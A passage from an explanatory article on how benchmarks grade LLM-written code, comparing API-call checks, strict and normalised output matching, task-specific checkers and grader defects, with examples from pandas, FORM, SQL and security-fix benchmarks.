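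The grader compares each part of the request separately and checks the request against the service's published specification, so it can distinguish a real parameter that is wrong for the task from one that doesn't exist. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the whole call, 60% of its requests were fully correct. Among the requests that ran, 91% had the right method but only 78% had the right address.

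This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one correct request. The researchers had a language model draft the tasks and then checked them all by hand. They corrected 58 of the 395 tasks (15%) for problems that included missing or ambiguous instructions. The grader also checks only the request, so it doesn't test whether the program can handle the service's reply.

A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), added 28 tasks from real projects on GitHub. In these tasks, the request often has to include the value of a variable from the surrounding program, such as a user's ID that a function receives as a parameter. The grader gives each of these variables a random value that the model never sees, so code that contains a guess instead of referring to the variable sends the wrong value and fails.

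Comparing requests can also be too strict. Maninger and colleagues found that when models could read the service's documentation, they tended to add optional parameters that the task didn't need. A common one was Asana's `opt_pretty`, which only makes the reply easier for a person to read. Such a request still works but fails because it no longer matches the expected configuration. On the original tasks, when the models already had the right address, documentation reduced requests with invented parameters by 60% on average, yet the share of correct requests hardly changed. Failing requests for unneeded optional parameters is partly justified, but only because the original benchmark's prompt includes an instruction to leave them out.

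### Candidates A to D again

In the sales example, the grade can depend on which part of the record the grader compares. Suppose the grader records calls to `groupby` and `mean`, as in the code above, and can use one of three rules. The first compares only the arguments, so the program must group by region and average the sales. The second compares the full fingerprint of the value that `mean` returned, as NovelAPIBench does. The third compares only the average for each region.

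| Candidate | What `mean` returned | Arguments | Full fingerprint | Averages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | DataFrame: North 15, South 40 | Pass | Fail (missed credit) | Pass |
| B | Series: North 20, South 40 | Pass (false credit) | Fail | Fail |
| C | No call | Fail (missed credit) | Fail (missed credit) | Fail (missed credit) |
| D | Series: North 15, South 40 | Pass (false credit) | Pass (false credit) | Pass (false credit) |

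Candidate B now fails under both rules that use the return value. The grader doesn't need to detect the dropped row, because the record contains the wrong average for North. As with strict output matching, this works only if the test table contains a small sale, so the grader should compare the candidate's record with the reference solution's on several random tables.

Candidate A fails the full fingerprint for the same reason it failed the strict output match. Recording a return value doesn't remove differences in output form if the grader still requires the same type and shape. The full fingerprint gives the worst result of the three rules in this example, since it passes only D, which returns an empty dictionary.

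Comparing only the averages corrects the grade for A. It gives a pass@1 of 0.5, which is correct only because the false credit for D cancels the missed credit for C.

D passes all three rules because its calls are identical to the reference solution's. The record contains what `mean` returned but not what the program did with it afterwards. Requiring `result` to be the same object that `mean` returned would catch D, but it would also fail programs that rounded the averages or converted them to a dictionary before returning them. To accept those programs and still reject D, the grader has to examine the final output.

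## How often does strict matching reject correct code?

Comparing final outputs would catch candidate D, but a strict output match would also fail candidates A and C, which are correct. How often strict matching rejects correct code on real benchmarks depends partly on what the grader compares. Some graders compare the candidate's source text with the reference solution's, while others run both programs and compare what they return. Researchers call both "exact match", but the two methods reject different programs.

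### Matching the source text

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared the two methods on queries for Joern, a tool that searches source code for things like user input reaching a database. The model gets a request in English and writes a query in Joern's language. Narasimhan ran each query and its reference query on the same Java project and compared the results, ignoring ordering and whitespace.

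When Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the queries directly, 16 of 60 attempts (26.7%) matched the reference text exactly and 26 (43.3%) returned the right result. Identical queries return identical results, so the 16 exact matches are among those 26, and text matching rejected the other 10, or 38% of the queries that worked. The gap was smaller when the model only filled in a structured form and ordinary code turned the form into a query, because that code always writes the same request in the same way.

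The 60 attempts provide less evidence than 60 separate tasks would, because they are three runs on each of 20 tasks, with settings that make a model's answers vary little. The ten rejected queries could therefore come from as few as four tasks. An incorrect query can also pass when results are compared on only one project, just as candidate B would pass on a table without small sales.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information*, looked at a narrower task, in which a model fills in one missing line of a Python or Java project. They mainly scored completions by whether the text matched the original line. When they read 50 completions that had failed, they judged three (6%) to be equivalent to the original. One of the three differed only in how it passed an argument:

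```python
convert_to_task(task, debug_enabled=self.debug_enabled)  # original
convert_to_task(task, self.debug_enabled)                # completion
```

The function's second parameter is `debug_enabled`, so the two calls do the same thing. An API check that binds arguments to parameters would pass the completion.

With only 50 completions, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 17%. Deng and colleagues' own method scored between 30% and 37%, depending on the model and benchmark. If 6% of its failures were really equivalent, its scores should have been about four points higher.

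The comparable share in Narasimhan's study is 10 of 44 failed queries, or 23%. The difference is probably partly because a model has less choice in how to write a single line in the middle of a function than a whole query. Narasimhan also used a looser standard, counting any query that returned the right result, whereas a line that did the job in another way wouldn't count as equivalent to the original.

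### Matching the output of FORM programs

FORM is a symbolic algebra language that particle physicists use for very large formulas. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, trained a small model, FORM-8B, to write FORM programs and compared it with much larger models. On two of the benchmarks, the basic score counts every program that runs without an error. A second score checks the answer as follows:

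1. The grader runs the candidate again and extracts the expressions that it prints as results.
2. For each expression in the reference output, FORM subtracts the candidate's expression.
3. The candidate passes if every difference is zero. Extra expressions don't count against it.

The grader subtracts the expressions instead of comparing their text, so it treats `b*b` and `b^2` as equal and ignores the order of terms. Chargeishvili calls this a strict output match, but it is closer to a normalised comparison because the expressions only have to be algebraically equal. If the grader rejects a correct program, notation is unlikely to be the reason.

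Instruct-100 has 100 open-ended instructions, and the check works on the 89 whose reference prints a named result. Tutorial-44 has 44 programs from a FORM tutorial, with instructions in plain English, and the check works on 41. All the models except FORM-8B also received a guide to FORM's syntax.

| Model | Instruct-100: ran | Instruct-100: matched | Tutorial-44: ran | Tutorial-44: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
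| FORM-8B | 83.0% | 18.0% | 43.2% | 14.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.0% | 5.6% | 54.5% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.0% | 5.6% | 31.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 48.0% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.0% | 3.4% | 20.5% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 9.8% |

The "matched" columns exclude tasks that the check can't grade, so Gemma 4 appears to match more Tutorial-44 programs than it ran. It ran five, and all five matched.

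Some of the programs that ran but did not match were wrong. One instruction asked for a loop that adds up powers of a symbol. FORM-8B's program ran, but each pass through the loop overwrote the previous total, so it printed only x⁵ instead of the sum of the powers from x to x⁵.

Other failures come from the instructions. Chargeishvili audited the 89 Instruct-100 tasks by hand and found that many were underspecified. In one, the reference multiplies its result by a symbol that isn't in the instruction. In another, the model must find the coefficient of "a specific term", but the instruction doesn't name the term. In a third, the model must declare two functions and replace them with "simpler expressions". FORM-8B used a + b and a − b, which led to the output 2a + 2b. A program that used other expressions would follow the instruction equally well but print something else.

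For this reason, Chargeishvili calls the strict score a lower bound. The audit doesn't count the underspecified tasks, so we can't tell from it how far the strict score is below the true score. For FORM-8B, the true score is somewhere between the 18% of programs that matched and the roughly 83% that ran.

FORM-8B did far better on a separate benchmark of 664 tasks whose instructions fully specify the computation. Its programs printed exactly the expected output 97.7% of the time, compared with 75.5% for GLM-5.2's. These tasks also resemble much of FORM-8B's training data and may be easier. Still, the scores show that even comparing printed text can pass most programs when the instruction specifies what to print.

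Underspecified tasks can also favour one model over another. FORM-8B's training data and the Instruct-100 references came from pipelines in the same family. Chargeishvili acknowledges that FORM-8B may have learned some of the references' arbitrary conventions, such as which symbol to carry through a calculation. Part of its lead over GLM-5.3 may come from matching those conventions.

### Errors in the graders of ReviveBench

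Graders can also reject correct work because of mistakes in their own code or reference data. Liu, Dai and colleagues recorded such mistakes while building ReviveBench (*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, 2026). Ten of the benchmark's tasks are to get broken scientific software running again, and 13 are to write an engine, such as a circuit simulator, from a written specification. Many of its graders allow a numerical tolerance or test a property of the result instead of requiring one exact output.

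The researchers still found 28 defects in the graders. Of these, 24 caused missed credit and two caused false credit, and the paper doesn't put the other two in either group. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

Several kinds of defect caused the missed credit:

- **Tolerances that the required method couldn't meet.** When the researchers solved every case by the method in the specification, they found four tolerances that this method didn't satisfy.
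- **A missing instruction.** Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference. The reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined.
- **A wrong reference.** Three models produced identical logs for an industrial controller, each one step earlier than the reference. The reference contradicted the specification's own worked example. Testing the grader on the reference implementation couldn't reveal this, because the same implementation had generated the expected answers.

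Agreement between models is a reason to check the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four candidates agreed on a figure that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring its area, and the grading code had not.

Two of the defects gave false credit. One let a circuit design pass even though the grader had found an input on which it failed, because the threshold required only 90% of the designs to be right. The other gave full marks for a fluid simulation to a program that only evaluated formulas printed in the specification. The program reported an error of zero, which the grader accepted without recalculating it.

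The ratio of 24 to 2 compares numbers of defects, and one defect can affect a single program or every program for a task, so missed credit isn't necessarily 12 times as common as false credit. False credit is probably also harder to notice, because people are more likely to recheck a failed program that looks right than one that passed.

### Security tests that fit only one solution

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, studied individual verdicts, so we can calculate a rate. Their tasks come from real software projects whose maintainers had fixed a security flaw. The researchers removed the affected feature and asked LLMs to write it again. The maintainers' tests, written at the time of the fix, then checked whether the new code was secure. The paper's system, also called AuraForge, writes a second set of tests for the same tasks. These tests try an attack and check whether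 it has any effect.

Wang and colleagues count a false positive when a test rejects secure code, denying it credit it deserves. Liu, Dai and colleagues use the term in the opposite sense, for a grader that accepts incorrect work.

The researchers ran both sets of tests on 2,450 solutions that had already passed the projects' ordinary tests. The two sets agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers treated those verdicts as correct. For the other 179, an LLM judge attacked each solution to find out which set of tests was wrong. The researchers checked 33 of the judge's rulings by hand and overturned two.

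| | Maintainers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure solutions rejected (missed credit) | 106 of 635 (16.7%) | 18 of 635 (2.8%) |
| Vulnerable solutions accepted (false credit) | 30 of 1,815 (1.7%) | 25 of 1,815 (1.4%) |

AuraForge's tests gave much less missed credit without giving more false credit. The difference came mostly from tests that fit only the maintainers' own solution, which account for 68 of the maintainers' 106 wrong rejections and only four of AuraForge's 18. The 68 break down as follows:

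| What the maintainers' test required | Secure solutions rejected |
|---|---|
| The exact form of a correct result | 34 |
| One particular safe reaction where others exist | 20 |
| The wording or type of an error | 7 |
| A helper function that only the maintainers' fix defines | 7 |

Nine more rejections came from tests that required protection against a different weakness, and 29 had other causes, such as tests that pass on some runs and fail on others.

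One example involves markdownify, a Python library that converts web pages to Markdown, a plain-text format. It converts an `<h3>` heading tag to a line starting with three `#` characters. An attacker could write `<h2000000000>` and make the program run out of memory trying to produce two billion `#` characters. The maintainers' fix treats any heading level above six as six, and their test requires `<h10>` to give the same output as `<h6>`. Four solutions failed the maintainers' test because they treated such tags as ordinary text, which is equally safe. All four passed AuraForge's tests, which check that the output stays short.

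Another example comes from Keras, a machine-learning library. A malicious model file could run code when a user opened it. The maintainers' test requires an error containing the words "arbitrary code execution", and two secure solutions failed it. One refused the file with a different message, and the other opened it with a restricted loader that couldn't run the attacker's code.

The 16.7% may be too low because the researchers labelled all 1,760 solutions that failed both sets of tests as vulnerable. Any secure solutions among them were also wrongly denied credit, but the study couldn't detect them.

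### Why there is no single rate

The share of correct code that gets rejected varies across benchmarks. It varies even within Wang and colleagues' study, where the maintainers' tests rejected 12.8% of secure solutions in Python and 24.1% in JavaScript, although the JavaScript figure is based on only 79 solutions.

The studies also divide by different totals. The 16.7% is a share of correct programs, while the 6% in the code-completion study is a share of failures. The share of failures that are wrong depends heavily on how good the model is. Suppose a model writes correct code for a share c of tasks, and a grader rejects a share m of correct programs but never passes an incorrect one. The share of its rejections that are wrong is then

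mc / (1 − c + mc)

If m is 5% and the model gets 40% of tasks right, only about 3% of the solutions marked as failures are actually correct. If the model gets 95% right, about half of them are. Correcting the grader therefore matters most when scores are high. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Its maintainers declared it solved after a new set-up for Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than their own. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the improvement was especially large once they fixed a few grading errors by hand.

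The choice of tasks has a similar effect. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems reported in software projects. OpenAI audited 27.6% of its tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working code. The audited tasks were the most likely to have faulty tests, so this figure doesn't represent the whole benchmark. It implies that at least 16% of all the tasks have this fault. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks are invalid, so the two estimates differ even after allowing for the choice of tasks. Epoch AI notes that its estimate depends on how strictly the assessor judges a task.

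OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, are broken. That figure includes tasks with weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, so it doesn't measure how often correct code is rejected either.

A benchmark's average score can also hide these errors. *CodeAssay* (2026), another coding benchmark, repaired its task descriptions, references and tests, then graded the same 1,890 programs again. The verdict changed from fail to pass for 87 programs and from pass to fail for 83. The overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points, although 9% of the verdicts had changed.

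### Which causes would an API check repair?

An API check helps when a candidate makes the expected calls and differs from the reference only in how it presents the answer. The table illustrates the main causes of missed credit using the sales task.

| Cause | Example | Would an API check repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Container type | The candidate returns a DataFrame instead of a Series | Yes, if it ignores `as_index` |
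| Ordering | With `sort=False`, the regions stay in the order in which they first appear | Yes, if it ignores `sort` |
| Number formatting | The candidate returns 15 instead of 15.0 | Usually, because the conversion comes after the required calls |
| Underspecified task | The instruction asks for "typical sales", which could be the mean or the median | Only if the open choice concerns the output form |
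| Wrong reference | The reference calls `sum` instead of `mean` | No, if the author takes the required calls from the reference |
| Test that fits one implementation | The candidate uses a loop, as candidate C does | No |

A normalised comparison can also handle the first three causes while still checking the answer. The FORM grader handles ordering and notation this way.

An API check is much less useful for underspecified tasks like those in Instruct-100. When an instruction doesn't say which expressions to substitute, two correct programs can use the same FORM statement with different arguments. Checking the arguments would fail one of them, while checking only the statement's name would pass both, along with any program that used the statement to make a nonsensical substitution.

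*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that task descriptions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two widely used Python benchmarks, also often don't determine what the hidden tests require. In *CodeAssay*, the auditors found 28 tasks whose tests required behaviour that the description didn't state, and seven whose reference failed or contradicted its own tests.

Wrong reference solutions are also common enough to matter. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that 17 of HumanEval's reference solutions, about one in ten, fail stronger tests, as do eight from MBPP. A faulty reference causes correct code to be rejected only if the benchmark takes an expected output from it on an input it handles wrongly. An API check avoids the problem only if the fault lies outside the calls it compares.

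A test that checks calls can reject correct code if it is written to fit one implementation. NocoBase, a platform for building database applications, had a flaw that let attackers insert their own commands into a database query. The maintainers' tests recorded the calls to the database and required the exact query text from their own fix. Wang and colleagues describe four solutions that blocked the attack but failed these tests. Three used a different library method, `findAll`, and the fourth worded its query differently.

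## Can outputs be compared without demanding one exact form?

A grader can tolerate differences of form without looking at API calls at all, by using a normalised comparison. A version for the sales task takes only a few lines:

```python
import math
from pandas import DataFrame

def normalise(output):
    if isinstance(output, DataFrame):
        output = output.set_index("region")["sales"]
    return {region: float(value) for region, value in output.items()}

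def same_answer(candidate, reference):
    a, b = normalise(candidate), normalise(reference)
    return a.keys() == b.keys() and all(
        math.isclose(a[region], b[region], rel_tol=1e-5) for region in b)
```

The first function turns a DataFrame, a Series or a dictionary into a dictionary that pairs each region with a number. The second checks that two outputs have the same regions and that their means for each region agree to within one part in 100,000.

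| Candidate | Output after conversion | Normalised comparison | API check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North 15, South 40 | Pass | Pass |
| B | North 20, South 40 | Fail | Pass (false credit) |
| C | North 15, South 40 | Pass | Fail (missed credit) |
| D | Empty | Fail | Pass (false credit) |

The comparison grades all four candidates correctly, while the API check grades only A correctly. The pass@1 of 0.5 is correct, this time without two errors cancelling out. Rejecting B still requires a test table with a small sale.

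The code handles only the forms that its author anticipated. If a correct candidate returned a DataFrame whose second column was named `mean_sales`, the conversion would raise an error and the candidate would fail. Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks need more general rules, and each rule ignores some kind of information that might matter.

### Containers, row order and duplicates

ARCADE is a benchmark of 1,082 pandas problems set in notebooks, which are documents that mix code, text and results. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks*, hired data scientists to write short requests of the kind they would type to an AI assistant. They asked the writers to describe the output wherever several forms were reasonable. Even so, about 45% of the requests in a small random sample were underspecified:

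| What the request left open | Share of underspecified requests |
|---|---|
| Which columns to return | 30% |
| A complex table layout, such as nested headers | 25% |
| The container for a list of items | 25% |
| Other complex outputs, or extra processing steps | 20% |

The grader converts lists, tuples, sets, NumPy arrays, Series and single-column DataFrames to one type before comparing them. It also passes a DataFrame that contains every column of the reference, even if it has extra columns. As Yin and colleagues describe these rules, neither covers candidate A, whose DataFrame has two columns, or candidate C, since dictionaries aren't among the converted types. They put the grader's false-negative rate (correct answers marked wrong) at under 10%.

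Graders for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, have relaxed their comparisons in other ways. They usually run the query and compare its result with that of a reference query. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out that two of the best-known benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, compare results differently. Spider's grader traces each output column to its database column, so it can ignore column order without mixing up the columns. BIRD's grader compares the results as sets of values, which discards duplicates, column order and the link between a value and its column.

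Comparing outputs as sets can give false credit because sets discard duplicates. Suppose the task asks for the distinct regions in the example, so the correct output is North, South. A query that lists the region of every sale returns North, North, South, but it would pass because the two outputs are equal as sets. Comparing multisets, which record how many times each row occurs, catches this error and still ignores row order.

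Any rule for comparing outputs will miss some errors. *Spider* (2018) warned that a wrong query can happen to return the same result as the right one, for example when both return an empty value.

### Matching rows and comparing numbers

Numerical tolerance is simple for a single number. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a programming contest problem in which a program must read two integers, T and X, and print T/X with an error of at most 0.001. A model's program printed the quotient to ten decimal places. It passed the contest's official tests but failed those in TACO, an earlier dataset that compares outputs as strings. For T = 8 and X = 3, the program prints 2.6666666667, which doesn't match the string 2.6666666666666665.

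Their own dataset, HardTests, has a checker for this problem that converts the printed text to a number and calculates T/X itself. It accepts the answer if either the absolute error or the relative error is at most 0.001. The "or" matters for large answers. If T is 100 and X is 1, the checker accepts 100.05 because the relative error is 0.0005, even though the absolute error is 0.05. An evaluator has to decide which kind of error the task allows before choosing the formula.

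A grader needs to apply the same test at every level of a nested output. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 33 tasks from computational mechanics, such as calculating how a beam resists bending. Its grader runs the candidate and the reference solution on the same inputs. It then compares numbers and arrays within a tolerance, including those nested inside lists, tuples and dictionaries, and fails the candidate at the first mismatch.

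This grader doesn't have to handle most differences in layout because the prompt specifies the layout. For one task, the prompt asks for a 12 × 12 matrix and gives the order of the 12 quantities that its rows represent. A task's author can also turn on a setting called `allow_negation_for_match`, presumably for results such as buckling modes, where a vector and its negative are equally valid.

Tables with unordered rows are harder, because a tolerance is useful only once the grader knows which rows to compare. The usual solution is to align the rows on a key, a column or group of columns that identifies each row. In the sales example the key is the region, so the grader compares North with North wherever it appears. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, do this for five tasks with floating-point results. A duplicate key or a key with no partner fails the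 candidate. For each pair of numbers, x from the candidate and y from the reference, they require

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|

where a is the absolute tolerance and r the relative tolerance. They set a and r equal and tried four values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which shows whether a verdict depends on the choice.

### Accepting extra columns

ARCADE accepts extra columns because a user can easily select the ones they need. *Spider 2.0* (2024) applies the same rule to database queries, and each task has settings for which columns count and whether row order matters. One task's settings count only the first and sixth columns and ignore row order.

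In *AptMQL-Bench*, Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026) apply a similar rule to MongoDB, a database that stores each record as a document with named fields. When the question asks for brand names, a query may return each brand's whole document, with its ratings and reviews. They accept this if the result has the same number of rows as the reference and contains every reference column with the same values. They also examined the queries by Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model they tested, that passed this rule but failed strict matching. All of them returned the correct answer plus extra fields. Because the rule already excludes extra rows and differing values, this mostly confirms that the grading code applies it correctly.

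The more serious objection is that a program can hedge by returning extra columns. *ARCS* (2026) deliberately permits this for ambiguous questions. If a question about revenue could mean gross or net, a model may return both in one table and get full marks without asking which the user meant. That is helpful when there are two reasonable readings and the columns have clear names. But a rule that ignores extra columns sets no limit on their number. In the sales example, a program could return the mean, median, total and maximum for each region and pass if the reference contained any one of them.

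Penalising extra columns would discourage this. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) treats results with extra columns as valid, since dropping a column is quick, but argues that the score should reflect the cost of processing unnecessary data. *SQLMorph* (2026) lets the evaluator decide whether to penalise them. It measures precision, the share of the candidate's cells that are correct, and recall, the share of the reference's cells that the candidate recovers. Suppose the reference has two columns, region and mean, and the candidate returns those two plus the median, total and maximum. Recall is 100%. Precision is 40% if the evaluator penalises extra columns and 100% if not.

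### Checkers written for one task

Some tasks have many correct answers with different values, so converting the outputs to a common form can't make them equal. A checker function for the task can test whether the answer meets the requirements instead. He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems in HardTests needed something other than string comparison. They had GPT-4o write these checkers from the problem statement and a correct program. Their prompt includes three examples:

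- **A list in any order.** The checker sorts both lists before comparing them.
- **Two integers, x and y, in a given range, where x divides y.** The checker tests the range and the division directly and doesn't need a reference answer.
- **A network in which some links have a direction and the program must choose directions for the rest without creating a loop.** If a solution exists, the checker confirms that the candidate's links appear in the input and that they form no loop.

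The checker in the third example could easily be too lenient. If it applied only those two tests, it would pass a program that reported a solution but printed no links, much as an API check passes candidate D. The checker must also confirm that every link in the input appears in the answer and that links with a fixed direction keep that direction.

He and colleagues compared HardTests' verdicts with official ones for programs by several models and by people. The missed-credit rates below are averages over four levels of difficulty:

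| Who wrote the programs | Missed credit with TACO's tests | Missed credit with HardTests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 21.1% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| People | 19.2% | 7.0% |

This can't all be attributed to checkers, because the two datasets also use different test inputs. But the table shows that a grader can accept more answers without passing more wrong programs. Among the GPT-4o programs that passed, 12.3% were wrong with TACO, compared with 6.8% with HardTests, whose tests are also harder.

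Writing the tests, including any checker, cost an average of $0.23 per problem. But competition problems have precise requirements and usually come with correct programs. A checker for a vague request is harder to write, because its author must first decide what counts as a correct answer.

### Adapting the test to the candidate

Another option is to leave the candidate's output alone and change the test. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) needed to do this in *AfterVibe*, where one AI agent rebuilt software from a description of another agent's code. The new version might do the same job with different function names, which would break the original tests.

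Their grader is itself an LLM agent, which first runs each test command unchanged. If a test fails because of a structural mismatch, meaning a difference in import paths, names or function signatures, the agent may adapt the test and run it again. It may not alter the assertions, the expected values or the candidate's code, and it can make only a limited number of changes. The rule doesn't cover the type of a return value, so a test that expected a Series would presumably still fail candidate A.

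Paltenghi and Chandra tested the grader on code that should fail by substituting worse code in 72 tasks where the original code had passed. Some runs in each group didn't finish, so the percentages are based on 66 to 72 runs.

| Code under test | Passed the flexible tests | Passed a separate check of required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 100% | 100% |
| About half of the changes removed | 42.4% | 47.0% |
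| Code from before the changes | 58.0% | 0% |
| Code from an unrelated task | 51.4% | 1.4% |

The flexible tests often passed code that did not do the task, mainly because many test commands existed before the change and checked little more than whether the software compiled. The experiment therefore shows that a careful rule for adapting tests can't make up for weak assertions, but it doesn't show that adapting tests causes incorrect code to pass. The separate check, in which an LLM answers yes-or-no questions about what the code should do, was much better at rejecting old and unrelated code.

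### How often is form the only problem?

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested whether outputs that fail strict matching because of a column name are otherwise correct. They used 30 tasks for Spark, a system for processing large tables, and adapted them from TPC-DS, a standard set of database queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote a plan, a program and its own tests for each task.

Their main comparison ignores row order and the capitalisation of column names. Otherwise, the columns must have the same names, types and order as the reference, and the two tables must contain the same rows, each the same number of times. The researchers tested the comparison on 57 cases with known answers. It accepted all 33 unmodified references and the three with shuffled rows, and it rejected all 21 with deliberate changes to names, values or other properties.

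| How the model revised its work | Passed its own tests | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Revision guided by test failures | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Revision guided by an audit of the requirements | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

None of the 81 programs that passed the model's own tests matched the reference. The researchers couldn't reproduce two of the references by rerunning the original queries, but none of the remaining 77 passing programs matched when those tasks were left out.

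Many of these mismatches looked like differences in form. In the last group, the researchers classified 15 failures as wrong column names and three as wrong numerical precision. Some of the required names weren't in the instructions. For instance, one reference had a column called `sum(sales)`, while the model's tests checked for `total_sales`.

The researchers then relaxed the comparison step by step for that group. They matched columns by position instead of name, converted numbers to a common type and sorted the rows. Even after all three steps, 27 of the 30 outputs failed. Of the three that matched, one matched only because the program returned a different number of rows when the researchers ran it again. Strict matching had therefore rejected only two outputs that were correct apart from their column names. All three outputs with the wrong precision also contained wrong values.

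Other errors were clearly substantive. In a repeat of ten tasks, one program used the wrong price column and inflated monthly sales about fiftyfold, yet passed all 16 of its own tests. Some of the 27 may still be reasonable answers to incomplete instructions, and the study used one model with mostly one attempt per task. Simpler tasks would probably produce a lower share of errors. But the result is a good reason to remove differences of form and then compare the values, which an API check doesn't do.

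### When the form is part of the task

A normaliser can discard a detail that the user asked for. If the sales task had required a Series, the code at the start of this section would wrongly pass A and C. If the task had required regions sorted by mean sales, the code would pass an unsorted answer, because comparing dictionaries ignores order. The Spark comparison has the same weakness, since it never checks the row order that the instructions specify.

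Each relaxation therefore needs a reason based on the task. Ignoring row order is reasonable when the instruction doesn't mention order, and a tolerance should reflect the precision the user needs. *Spider 2.0*'s settings for individual tasks allow for this better than a single benchmark-wide rule.

Comparison rules that are harmless separately can also let wrong answers pass when combined. Suppose a program calculates the right averages but swaps the labels, giving 40 for North and 15 for South. If the grader converts the program's Series to a plain list, it drops the labels, and if it also ignores order, it treats [40, 15] as equal to [15, 40]. The program then passes although both of its answers are wrong. An evaluator can catch such combinations by running the grader on deliberately broken outputs, as Liu, Yang and colleagues did with their 21 altered tables.

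Normalising also requires an output the grader can interpret, which rules out some tasks, such as setting up a component of a web service.

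## How often does an API check give the wrong verdict?

An API check passes some wrong programs if it covers only a few details of a call, and fails some correct ones if it requires a close match with the reference.

### Right calls in wrong programs

Each pair of lines below contains the calls an API check would look for, but the code is wrong. The first two pairs are meant to find the mean sales per region.

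```python
# Wrong data: equal sales in the same region count only once
df = df.drop_duplicates()
result = df.groupby("region")["sales"].mean()

# Unchecked argument: nrows=2 loads only the first two sales
df = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", nrows=2)
result = df.groupby("region")["sales"].mean()

# Wrong order: takes the first two sales instead of the largest two
first = df.head(2)
result = first.sort_values("sales", ascending=False)

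# Missing step: doesn't close the file, so a crash could lose the text
file = open("report.txt", "w")
file.write(report)

# Discarded result: sort_values returns a sorted copy, and df stays unsorted
df.sort_values("sales")
result = df

# Missing guard: crashes if the region has no sales
means = df.groupby("region")["sales"].mean()
result = means.loc[region]
```

Stricter rules can catch several of these mistakes, but they also reject some correct programs. A rule that `sort_values` must come before `head` would catch the wrong order, but it would fail `df.nlargest(2, "sales")`, which finds the two largest sales without either call. A rule that requires a call to `close` would fail a program that opens the file in a `with` block, because Python closes the file automatically.

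Output tests can miss the same mistakes. The missing guard has no effect unless a test looks up a region without sales, and the unclosed file usually causes no trouble in a short script. This is one reason to write rules about API use even when a benchmark can run the code.

### Missing steps and error handlers in Java

Zhong and Wang (2024), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, used such rules to grade answers to 1,208 programming questions. The questions came from the help site Stack Overflow and concerned 18 widely used Java APIs. Each prompt named the API to use. The researchers had 41 rules of three kinds:

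- **A guard before the call.** For example, the program should check whether a file exists before creating it.
- **An order of calls.** The program should call `close` after writing to a file.
- **A surrounding structure.** The program should make certain calls inside a try-catch block, which is how Java handles errors.

Their checker parses the answer and lists its calls and control structures in order. It then finds the longest sequence the list shares with the rule, and reports a misuse if part of the rule is missing. In one example, an answer reads a file inside a try-catch block but never closes it. A simple API check would find the call to `read` and pass the answer, but this checker fails it because `close` is missing.

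GPT-4 broke a rule in 62% of its answers, or 69% of those that the researchers counted as compilable. When the prompt included a correct example of the same API, the rate among compilable answers fell to 54%.

These figures don't measure how often a simple API check gives false credit. Zhong and Wang kept only questions whose Stack Overflow answer misused the API, so people had also got these tasks wrong. They didn't test whether the programs worked, and many programs that break a rule would work most of the time. The models date from 2023.

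The rules can also pass faulty code. In an example from Zhong and Wang, GPT-3.5 corrects its answer after seeing a good one. The new answer catches errors, as the rule requires, but it no longer closes the file, which the earlier answers did. Java's `PrintWriter` holds text in memory until the program closes or flushes it, so the text would probably never reach the file. The code as printed also wouldn't compile, because Java doesn't allow a `PrintWriter` to be created from a file name and the value `true`.

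### Four kinds of misuse

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, studied mistakes in single calls. They took Python and Java code from GitHub, hid either a method's name or its arguments, and had three models fill the gap. An answer passed if its syntax tree exactly matched that of the original code. Two of the researchers then sorted the mistakes in a sample of failed answers into four kinds. The shares below are for Python method names filled in by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

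| Kind of misuse | Example | Share of failed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: the method or argument doesn't exist | `MathTools.setCubic` instead of `MathTools.checkIntervalContains` | 29.4% |
| Intent: a real method that does the wrong job | `np.abs`, which removes minus signs, instead of `vx.magnitude`, which measures a vector's length | 23.6% |
| Missing item: a required call or argument is absent | `setPrivateDataDirectorySuffix` without its second argument | 8.1% |
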